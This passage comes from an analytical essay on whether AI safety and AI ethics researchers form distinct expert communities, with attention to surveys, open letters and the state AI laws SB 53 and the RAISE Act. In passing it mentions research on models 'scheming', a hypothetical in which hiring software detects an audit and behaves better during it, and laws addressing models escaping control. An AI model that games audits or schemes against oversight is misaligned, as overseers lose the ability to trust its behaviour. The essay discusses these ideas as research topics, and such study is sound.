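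They define an epistemic community as having clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This definition is looser than Haas's because it doesn't require shared causal beliefs or a common policy enterprise. A community that meets it may not even satisfy his criterion of shared tests, because people can use the same forum and disagree about what a forecast proves. Safety researchers do disagree about such things. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, calling the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided".

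Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study AI ethics in depth so that they could describe AI safety in detail. That is reasonable for one article, but it means the article can't show whether AI safety researchers are more tightly knit than AI ethics researchers, or more inclined to trust one another. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, funders and favourite authors, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that there is hardly any equivalent research on them.

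How the article came to be published is relevant to what counts as evidence. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of First Monday. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, discussed the issue in a podcast with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Burrell had looked for papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher, from a group she thought might be called the "AI ethics community". The contributors then reviewed one another's work. Metcalf called the process "supportive" and said that earlier reviewers had often found the papers too negative or too quick to generalise about people. He thought the papers were empirical and that those reviewers were enforcing a norm against criticising their own field.

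Metcalf may well be right about those reviewers. But critics of AI safety often complain about groups that find ordinary peer review hostile and arrange for sympathetic colleagues to do it instead. That arrangement doesn't make the article wrong, and readers can check much of its evidence because the forums are public.

### Why safety researchers work outside journals

Speed is the reason safety researchers give most readily. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they don't have time to write papers.

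Access to models matters too. Companies keep their best models closed, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study them. But Transformer reports that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do.

Peer review in computer science is also often bad. It is unpaid and difficult, and overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. The machine learning conference ICML has condemned the practice.

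Some researchers think their work doesn't suit a journal or conference. One participant in *Publish or perish*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had worked full-time on alignment for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it, and said this was an easy decision. The participant had nothing to share that would suit a machine learning conference and thought blog posts conveyed technical detail well to specialists. Krueger has heard less flattering reasons. He reports that when he asks safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish, they tend to say that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write machine learning papers, or are too busy.

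The argument from speed is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. A test of a model that its developer will replace within months loses much of its value during a long review. The argument that machines will seek power whatever their goals has been around for more than a decade, and another three months of criticism would not make it less valuable. Posting work early also doesn't rule out reviewing it later. Researchers throughout machine learning release preprints before a conference accepts them.

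Transformer describes several problems caused by insularity. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. Much of the money comes from a small circle of donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on the transition to very powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings may mistake agreement among friends for evidence that they are right.

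Researchers' prior beliefs could affect results in work on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare this work to the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which scientists saw more language in the animals' behaviour than was there. They observe that most papers reporting scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that very powerful AI was near. The critics take the risk seriously and want better evidence.

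A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If that is right, the research that companies publish is biased toward AI's benefits, which should worry both safety and ethics researchers.

Navaie's pilot study gives some idea of how often outsiders check alignment research. None of the ten alignment papers in the study cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie coded them alone. A paper also can't easily cite a replication of a result it is reporting for the first time, so a fairer study would look for checks published afterwards. Navaie had no sample of ethics papers for comparison.

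### How 93 researchers rated studies of people

Bo and colleagues asked researchers directly which evidence they value. They were interested in research with human subjects, which includes interviews, surveys, fieldwork and experiments in which people use an AI system. The 93 self-described safety and ethics researchers in their survey came mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Each chose a main research area, and 17 also gave interviews:

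| Main area | What it includes | Survey | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Model training and evaluation, alignment, interpretability, proofs | 32 | 6 |
| **Sociotechnical** | Psychology, human–computer interaction, empirical fairness research, social science | 26 | 5 |
| **Governance** | Policy, law, economics | 25 | 4 |
| **Normative** | Philosophy, ethical theory | 10 | 2 |

Sociotechnical researchers did more research with people than technical or governance researchers, and were more interested in doing it. But in every group, more researchers said such research would be useful to them than did it.

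The survey also described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be for each, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some methods involved people, such as testing a new feature with users, and others didn't, such as building an automated benchmark. Bo and colleagues then estimated how much higher participants rated the methods that involved people. For sociotechnical researchers considering a serious risk that already exists, the advantage was 0.74 points. It was 0.33 points smaller for future risks, 0.38 smaller for less serious ones, and 0.32 smaller when the participant was a technical researcher. If these effects simply add up, the model predicts the following advantages:

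| Risk | Sociotechnical | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biased decisions** (serious, current) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| **Human extinction** (serious, future) | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| **Loss of programming skills** (less serious, current) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| **Loss of minority languages** (less serious, future) | 0.03 | −0.29 |

The technical researchers therefore still preferred evidence from people when the question was about biased decisions. The kind of risk mattered about as much as who was answering. The extinction figures also depend on the methods the survey offered. One was to ask teams that had deployed powerful systems about worrying behaviour, which is quite different from interviewing the victims of a harm.

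The answers about obstacles suggest that standards of proof are not the main reason technical researchers are reluctant to do studies with people. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated uncertainty about how to do such studies at 1.9 as an obstacle, compared with 0.87 among sociotechnical researchers. Both groups rated doubts about whether the studies are useful or robust at only 1.1. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle overall, followed by lack of money. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of people that would have cost $300,000.

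Some interviewees disagreed about validity. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, while a sociotechnical researcher defended careful studies of only ten people. But researchers' views didn't always match their discipline. A technical researcher complained about colleagues' obsession with a single metric, and a governance researcher called existing randomised trials of people working with AI badly designed.

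The sample has several limits. Most participants worked in universities, 91 per cent were in North America or Europe, and only seven came from industry. People who agreed to an interview probably already liked research with human subjects, as did the research team, who have all done such research. Bo and colleagues think people hostile to it were less likely to take part, so the true differences may be larger. The four groups also don't correspond exactly to safety and ethics. Someone who builds benchmarks for racial bias could reasonably have chosen "technical", and 77 of the 93 said they worked in more than one area.

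### Shared doubts about evaluations

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report an apparent agreement between AI ethics and AI safety about evidence. They had a language model label the topics in each of the 163 papers in their collection that engage seriously with the other field, then group those topics into themes. The most common theme, "Safety claims must earn evidential authority", appeared in about 53 of the 71 ethics papers (74.65 per cent) and 70 of the 92 safety papers (76.09 per cent). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh infer that both fields question what evaluations can establish.

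One ethics paper and one safety paper both discuss construct validity, which means whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. The ethics paper's criticism is that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. The safety paper, which is about interpretability, describes how a tool meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may really be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation.

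The percentages are weaker evidence than the examples. A paper needed only one relevant label to count towards the theme, and a paper that proposes a new safety benchmark could qualify without expressing doubt about benchmarks in general. Across all the themes, 71 per cent of the labels were for endorsing a risk or remedy, 26 per cent for qualified acceptance, and about 1 per cent for outright disagreement. Nobody independently checked this part of the language model's work. The 163 papers are also less than 5 per cent of the collection, and people who write about the other field are probably more interested than most in what counts as evidence.

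Even if the doubt is as common as these figures suggest, it is only part of a shared test of validity, because people can reject the same evidence and still disagree about what would be enough. Suppose a company announces that its hiring software scored 98 per cent on a fairness benchmark. The hiring auditor and a researcher who tests models for deception would both refuse to accept this as proof. The auditor would send in paired applications and perhaps interview rejected applicants. If men and women did equally well, she might be satisfied. The deception researcher might not be, because the software could have detected the audit and behaved better than usual. He would want to examine its internal workings, which the auditor might regard as irrelevant to whether women are getting jobs.

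Psychologists and many other scientists also use construct validity as a standard, so sharing it doesn't set AI risk experts apart as a community. A more specific shared test may be developing around "uplift" studies, randomised trials of how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something, such as plan an attack. Several of Bo and colleagues' interviewees favoured them. These studies involve real people, as ethics researchers often want, and produce the controlled comparisons that technical researchers trust. However, Bo and colleagues criticise them for measuring average effects in artificial settings without drawing on what social scientists already know about that problem.

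The two fields look less separate in what they count as evidence than in their causal beliefs, but neither is clearly united. Safety researchers disagree about interpretability and scheming, and among ethics researchers, an auditor's statistics have little in common with an ethnographer's field notes. The choice of experts still matters when a panel has to grade evidence as strong or weak. A panel of technical safety researchers might dismiss 30 interviews with data workers as anecdotes, while a panel of fieldworkers might dismiss a forecast of extinction as guesswork. A mixed panel could easily give both a low grade, and a reader who saw only the grades might conclude that experts aren't worried about either harm.

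## Comparing policy aims

Haas's last criterion, a common policy enterprise, requires members of an epistemic community to favour the same measures for the same problems, as the ozone scientists did. Safety and ethics researchers often favour the same measure for different problems. For instance, both may want outside audits of AI systems, but safety researchers want to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, while ethics researchers want to find out whether it discriminates against women.

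### Three statements from 2023

The best-known demands from either field date from the spring of 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a halt to training the most powerful systems. The research it cited included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper that criticised the race to build ever larger language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, issued a formal response on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* two months later.

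| | Pause letter | Reply | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request** | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and agree on safety rules that outside experts audit | Regulate for transparency and accountability, and prevent exploitative labour practices | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| **Addressed to** | AI labs, or governments if the labs refuse | Regulators | Nobody in particular |
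| **Grounds** | Propaganda, lost jobs, and machines that might replace people or escape their control | Harm that people and companies already do with automated systems | Extinction |

Several prominent safety researchers signed the pause letter. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* names Stuart Russell as a signatory, and CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* says that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on existential risk at Cambridge, told the BBC why he had signed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, gave his reasons in a blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, where he complained that companies were accelerating at the expense of "the precautionary principle and ethics". Russell and Bengio also signed the extinction statement, along with Hinton and Hendrycks.

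Ethics researchers were more divided. None of the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors is among the extinction statement's leading signatories, but Kasirzadeh is, and so is Marian Croak, who then led Google's centre for responsible AI. Virginia Dignum, who is known for her work on responsible AI, and five colleagues opposed the pause in *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI* (Dignum, Balkenius et al., 2023) and called for multidisciplinary research and better governance instead.

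The three main requests have little in common, but a list near the end of the pause letter comes much closer to what ethics researchers want. It includes new regulators, auditing and certification, liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic media, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes Gebru and her co-authors as saying that they agreed with a number of these recommendations and had proposed some of them in 2021. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations.

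According to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender agreed with the letter that AI labs were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone was building a "digital mind". Mitchell objected partly on practical grounds, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. California legislators later avoided this problem by defining the most advanced models by the computing power used to train them.

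An ethics researcher would also notice that the letter's list leaves out appeals for people whom a system has wrongly refused, and the pay and conditions of data workers.

The extinction statement can't show that its signatories have a common policy enterprise, because it doesn't propose a policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, although the pause letter had asked labs like theirs to stop training. The organisers did not ask anyone to choose between present and future harm, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address harm that people already suffer. The statement is only one sentence long, but signatories could still read it differently. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then wrote on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction".

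### Why people signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried*, written for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Very few had signed because they expected a pause, and most did not foresee the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

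Some signatories could be counted as ethics researchers. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who has studied bias on the web, signed even though he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Alan Winfield, a specialist in robot ethics, signed to get regulators' attention. The worries people raised included lost jobs, environmental damage, the concentration of power and "AI colonialism", all familiar subjects at FAccT.

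The 37 contributors were volunteers from among the earliest signatories, many of whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to the views of the tens of thousands of people who signed later. Still, the answers show that a signature is weak evidence of someone's aims, let alone their field. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges that not all signatories fully agree with the institute. A compiler who used the letter to find AI safety researchers would wrongly include Baeza-Yates and Winfield.

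### Eight kinds of remedy

Individual remedies are easier to compare than whole letters. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded both the risks and the remedies in the 3,555 papers they reviewed, and found overlap in areas including auditing, privacy and ways of making systems follow human values. The table combines their findings with the statements from 2023. "Shared" means people in both fields ask for that kind of measure, though they may disagree about what it should cover.

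| Remedy | Position | Details |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on training or release** | Disputed | Many safety researchers backed a pause, while Dignum and colleagues opposed it |
| **Tests before release** | Shared | Ethics researchers test mainly for unfair results, safety researchers for dangerous abilities and unreliable behaviour |
| **Outside audits** | Shared | The pause letter asks for them, and ethics researchers have developed many of the methods |
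| **Incident reports** | Shared, but safety researchers press harder for them | Recent US state laws cover only very severe incidents |
| **Liability** | Shared | The pause letter asks for it, and ethics papers look for gaps in it |
| **Rights of recourse** | Favoured by ethics researchers | Safety papers hardly mention them |
| **Data and labour protections** | Privacy shared, labour favoured by ethics researchers | Both fields work on privacy, but ethics papers pay much more attention to working conditions |
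| **Control of open-weight models** | Disputed | People disagree within each field as well as between them |

Few researchers pursue even the shared remedies together. In papers that try to combine the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for the idea that public oversight needs both knowledge and enforceable powers, which covers audits and incident reports. It appeared in 13 of the 38 safety papers but only 1 of the 21 ethics papers. It was more common in ethics papers that criticize the safety field's view of the problem, appearing in 7 of 26. These numbers are small, so the exact proportions don't mean much.

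Researchers can also agree that something is harmful without favouring the same remedy, and a safety researcher who lists bias among the dangers of AI may not plan to work on it. Among papers that engage seriously with the other field, 42 to 50 per cent discuss discrimination and similar harms, depending on the type of engagement, compared with 35 per cent of other papers. But 18 to 25 per cent propose ways to make systems fairer, compared with 30 per cent of other papers. These differences are in the same direction for every type of engagement, but they are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

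Remedies can also conflict. An ethics paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote reports that methods for reducing toxic speech from language models can bias the models against marginalised groups. A regulator who required such methods for safety could therefore introduce biases that the hiring auditor would have to find. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying these interactions systematically, including who gets hurt when safeguards conflict.

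The sharpest dispute is about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter because the developer has published their parameters. People who worry about misuse point out that a developer can't withdraw such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards. Those more concerned about corporate power see a benefit in the same facts. One paper in the collection argues that open weights protect users if a company changes its strategy, while another warns that expensive access to AI may be colonial. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that people mainly disagree about how much centralised control of AI is justified.

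This dispute is harder to settle than one about the length of a pause, because it follows from different beliefs about what causes harm. Leaving very capable systems with a few well-guarded companies makes sense if the main danger is that malicious people will get hold of them, but it makes matters worse if the main danger is the power of those companies. Some papers in both fields discuss compromises, such as releasing a model in stages or only to certain users. Opinion doesn't divide neatly by field, since some ethics researchers study the risks of open-weight models and who should be liable for them.

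Limits on development may offer more common ground than the dispute over the pause suggests. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, has also asked for public consent, though for different reasons. In AI Now's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate*, she says AI is pushing down wages and harming the environment, and wants the public to have a say in "whether and under what conditions" people use it. Both sides could welcome a public vote on AI, though they might disagree about the result.

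### The coalitions behind two state laws

In 2025 California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and organisations from both sides supported them. Most of the public statements come from advocacy groups rather than individual researchers, so they are only indirect evidence of what people in either field think.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect certain employees who raise concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes supporters as a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups, plus the developer Anthropic. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the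 bill.

The supporters had quite different reasons:

- A letter of support that Encode AI (2025) hosts on its website argues that avoiding catastrophic harm is worth far more than the bill would cost.
- Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), whose signatories include Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, compares AI to social media and the harm it did to children.
- Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) welcomes wider access to computing power, because the law also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.
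- Jessica Newman, who studies AI risk management at Berkeley, told the California State Senate that the law would produce public information that helps people spot threats in time.

The law's text matches the first and last reasons much better than it matches the concern about children. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

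Suppose an advanced model screens job applicants for thousands of employers and wrongly rejects 200,000 women, each of whom loses $10,000 in pay. The total loss is $2 billion, twice SB 53's threshold. The law still would not treat it as a catastrophe, because wage losses from biased hiring don't involve any of the kinds of conduct the law lists. The hiring auditor could support the law for other reasons, but it wouldn't help her with her work.

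Some supporters of SB 53 therefore also needed other laws. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed TechEquity Action among the bill's supporters. That month, TechEquity Action signed the Consumer Federation of America's *SB 69 Letter of Support* (2025), which backs another California bill, arguing that the state must be able to enforce civil rights and consumer protections against opaque automated decisions. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy signed letters for both bills. These groups seem to have seen SB 53 as part of a broader programme.

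Both fields want outside audits, but the bill that passed does not require them. The July amendments would have made developers hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the latest changes, so an organisation listed as a supporter may have endorsed a stronger bill than the one that passed.

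SB 53 also includes ethicists but classes them separately from AI experts. The consortium that is to design CalCompute has 14 members, and four of the seats are for experts in technology and AI. Ethicists come under stakeholder groups "with relevant expertise and experience", alongside consumer advocates.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) lists the main differences, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new office to enforce the law. Accountable Tech (2025), which campaigns against the power of technology companies, supported the act as protection against bioweapons and automated crime. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, posted on a safety forum, urged readers to lobby for the bill.

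Parents also campaigned for the law. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) helped organise a letter from more than 150 of them and signed a coalition letter that repeats the California campaign's argument about social media almost word for word. The repetition suggests that the campaigners coordinated well, but not that parents and safety researchers share a theory of how AI does harm, since the law itself deals with severe risks such as bioweapons and automated crime.

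The dispute over openness also arose in New York. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, academics and nonprofits, told legislators that the RAISE Act would undermine the state's position as a centre of AI innovation. IBM and Meta founded the alliance, so commercial interests may have influenced its view. But some researchers who study corporate power make similar arguments for open models, and a campaigner who wants to limit that power could reasonably support or oppose the bill.

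The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models combines several remedies, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the most advanced models. Companies can sign individual chapters, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the one on safety and security. In their campaign for New York's RAISE Act, the bill's sponsors cited developers' willingness to sign up to the European code as proof that New York's requirements were feasible (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*).

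### The fight over federal pre-emption

Groups with different motives can work together most easily when they only have to oppose something. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute with Myers West, called the plan unconscionable. She says in the AI Now Institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing* that states have to protect people from harms that "are no longer theoretical", and mentions children, workers and privacy.

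The idea returned in June 2026 with a draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates revolted against the bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the plan did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". Amendments that satisfied one side might not have satisfied the other.

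A Senate draft in September came closer to separating the two groups. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. A researcher who fears loss of control might accept losing the state laws in exchange for the power to block a model. An auditor who relies on state rules about automated decisions would lose those rules and gain little, unless the duty of care also covered discrimination.

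The results of a survey about pre-emption could therefore depend heavily on its wording. Suppose 80 per cent of both safety researchers and ethics researchers oppose a simple ban on state AI laws. If the question adds a federal power to block unsafe models, opposition might fall to 40 per cent among safety researchers but only to 76 per cent among ethics researchers.

| Who is on the list | Oppose a simple ban | Oppose a ban with a power to block models |
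|---|---|---|
| **Safety only** | 80% | 40% |
| **Safety and ethics** | 80% | 58% |

These figures are invented, but they show when it matters who counts as an AI risk expert. It makes no difference on the simple question. On the question that legislators are more likely to face, most experts on a narrow list would support the bargain or be indifferent to it, while most on a wide list would oppose it.

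### Belfield's single community

Before the disputes of 2023, Belfield (2020) had described AI experts as a single epistemic community with aims in both fields. His paper, *Activism by the AI Community*, surveyed campaigns between 2013 and 2019. The community he describes is very broad, including researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers, and he says they share causal beliefs, notions of validity and policy projects.

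Belfield gives three main examples of their activism. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a letter against autonomous weapons. Others promoted ethics and safety through statements of principle and new research groups. Belfield lists the workshop that grew into FAccT alongside OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Technology workers also pressured their employers. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

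Ahmed and her colleagues studied only safety researchers, and describe a community whose central concern is existential risk. Belfield describes a community that wants AI to be ethical, safe and beneficial, and that also opposes some military work and particular decisions by managers. Depending on which paper they read, readers would expect AI experts to worry about extinction or to have views on weapons contracts. Both descriptions could be accurate, because they are about different people.

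Belfield's claim about shared causal beliefs is the weakest part of his argument. He supports it mainly with signs of a common culture, such as attending the same conferences and signing the same letters, and doesn't compare what people thought would cause harm. He also notes that other scholars doubted whether experts on military AI were united enough to have much influence. He calls the community cohesive partly by comparison with people who wanted to treat military AI as unproblematic, which is closer to Adler's idea of factions with a common rival than to Haas's criteria.

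His second explanation for the campaigns' success, which doesn't require shared beliefs, is that AI specialists were scarce and expensive, so companies couldn't easily replace them. One small survey in Britain found that 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general. Google's managers had reason to listen to employees who might resign, whether or not those employees agreed about why Project Maven was wrong. Scarcity could explain a victory over an employer, but it is less useful for explaining influence on governments.

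Haas's test of withdrawal is a better way to tell a coalition from an epistemic community. If strong new evidence emerged that advanced models can't help anyone make a weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or escape control, safety researchers who supported SB 53 because of those risks ought to lose interest in it. The parents worried about another social media disaster would probably keep campaigning, and Economic Security California Action would still want its public computing cluster. A survey can approximate this test by asking people which laws they support and what evidence would change their minds.

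## How ethics and safety researchers have drawn the line against each other

People who compile lists of experts usually draw on existing sources. If they take names from a forum's membership, a funder's grants or a conference programme, their lists will reflect earlier decisions about who belonged there, some of which came out of a quarrel between ethics and safety researchers. Asking people which field they work in doesn't fully solve the problem, because some will choose their answer to avoid being associated with people in the other field.

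The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for the ways scientists mark who is inside and outside their field. They can do this through hostile essays, membership rules or funding criteria.

### Why some ethics researchers reject "AI safety"

The best-known attack on AI safety came from Timnit Gebru, who had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Wired published her essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022), on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gebru described effective altruism as "an overwhelmingly white male group" that had gained "alarming levels of influence". She argued that its ideas were driving AI research and had created "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety.

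The essay ends by offering Te Hiku Media as an alternative. It built language technology to help revive te reo Māori, and its data licence is meant to ensure that Māori benefit first. Gebru preferred projects like this to being saved from "a hypothetical AGI apocalypse imagined by the privileged few". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

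In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the argument to a group of seven movements and beliefs that they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these involve hopes of transforming humanity through technology, while longtermism, a view Torres used to hold, gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an attempt to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

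Gebru and Torres trace that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They say that tradition's racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement talks about safety "to evade accountability". Their engineering argument, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols.

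The engineering argument is stronger than the argument from eugenics. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it has to carry, and Navaie reached a similar conclusion about the limits of testing general-purpose AI. Many safety researchers would agree but reply that companies are building such systems anyway, so somebody has to study how they fail. The argument from eugenics is weaker because a movement's origins don't show whether its present claims are true. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, and the hiring auditor still uses their methods. To show that the prejudices survive, Gebru and Torres need evidence about people who work on AI now.

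Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts part of the theory. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives, but both assume that AI will transform the world and that human minds aren't unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections. But sharing premises doesn't mean sharing an ideology, and plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry more about it than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

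The mathematician Olle Häggström also defends AI safety against this attack. In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), he argues that the conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. In a more detailed 2024 draft of the chapter, he explains that Torres distrusts even the safety researchers who want to slow AI down, because Torres expects them to join the race to superintelligence once they think they have solved alignment. Häggström admits that some facts fit this account. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement and carried on racing, and until around 2022 many safety researchers avoided talking about a slowdown for fear of looking like Luddites.

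These arguments affect how people describe themselves. A researcher who agrees with Gebru and Torres might spend years developing safety protocols for medical software and still tick "AI ethics" or "neither" on a questionnaire, because "AI safety" to her means a movement she opposes. Survey designers can reduce this problem by asking people what harms they study as well as their field.

### How safety researchers have kept ethics at a distance

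Safety researchers have more often ranked ethics below their own work than attacked it. After Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, an interviewer asked him about Gebru's concerns. He said they were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had forced out, as it had Gebru, told Fortune (2023) that it was "a privilege" to skip discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography of women and jump to "something farther off".

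When Hinton later said that superintelligence is a more serious threat than bias, he added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of maliciously cutting this part, 14 words in all, when they quoted him. The cut makes Hinton seem to dismiss bias, when he was ranking it below superintelligence. But a ranking can still exclude people when places are scarce. If a panel has room for three experts and the organiser fills it from the top of Hinton's ranking, the hiring auditor won't get a seat, even if Hinton considers her work urgent.

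The same ordering underlies the narrow working definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini found among safety researchers. Another objection, which Roytburg and Miller call the "Scoping Argument", is that the remedies ethics researchers propose may not be tractable. That may be fair criticism of a proposal to end structural inequality, but it doesn't apply to an audit of hiring software, which is a much better-defined job than aligning a superintelligence.

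Membership rules can exclude people without anyone arguing that they don't belong. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher must gain "significant trust" from existing members. According to Transformer, the suggested way to do this is to post a lot of great alignment work on LessWrong, the more open forum that the Alignment Forum grew out of, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not sufficient. The rule would exclude both the auditor and a professional alignment researcher who publishes only at conferences. Anyone who compiles a list of experts by starting with the forum's members will therefore get a list narrower than the field of AI safety.

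People inside this system have practical reasons for it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been hiring, told Transformer that someone he already knew was much easier to assess than "a random person from the internet". Some of the exclusion also came from universities. David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone who wants to recruit them to a religion.

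Funding has reinforced the separation. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations turned to private donors, very often with strong ties to effective altruism. The same donors fund much of the training of new researchers. Applications to MATS, one such programme, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Donors' priorities helped decide what MATS teaches, so a list of young safety researchers drawn from its alumni would be convenient but would partly reflect those priorities. Ethics organisations have their own donors, such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations, and a list drawn from those grants would favour ethics researchers.

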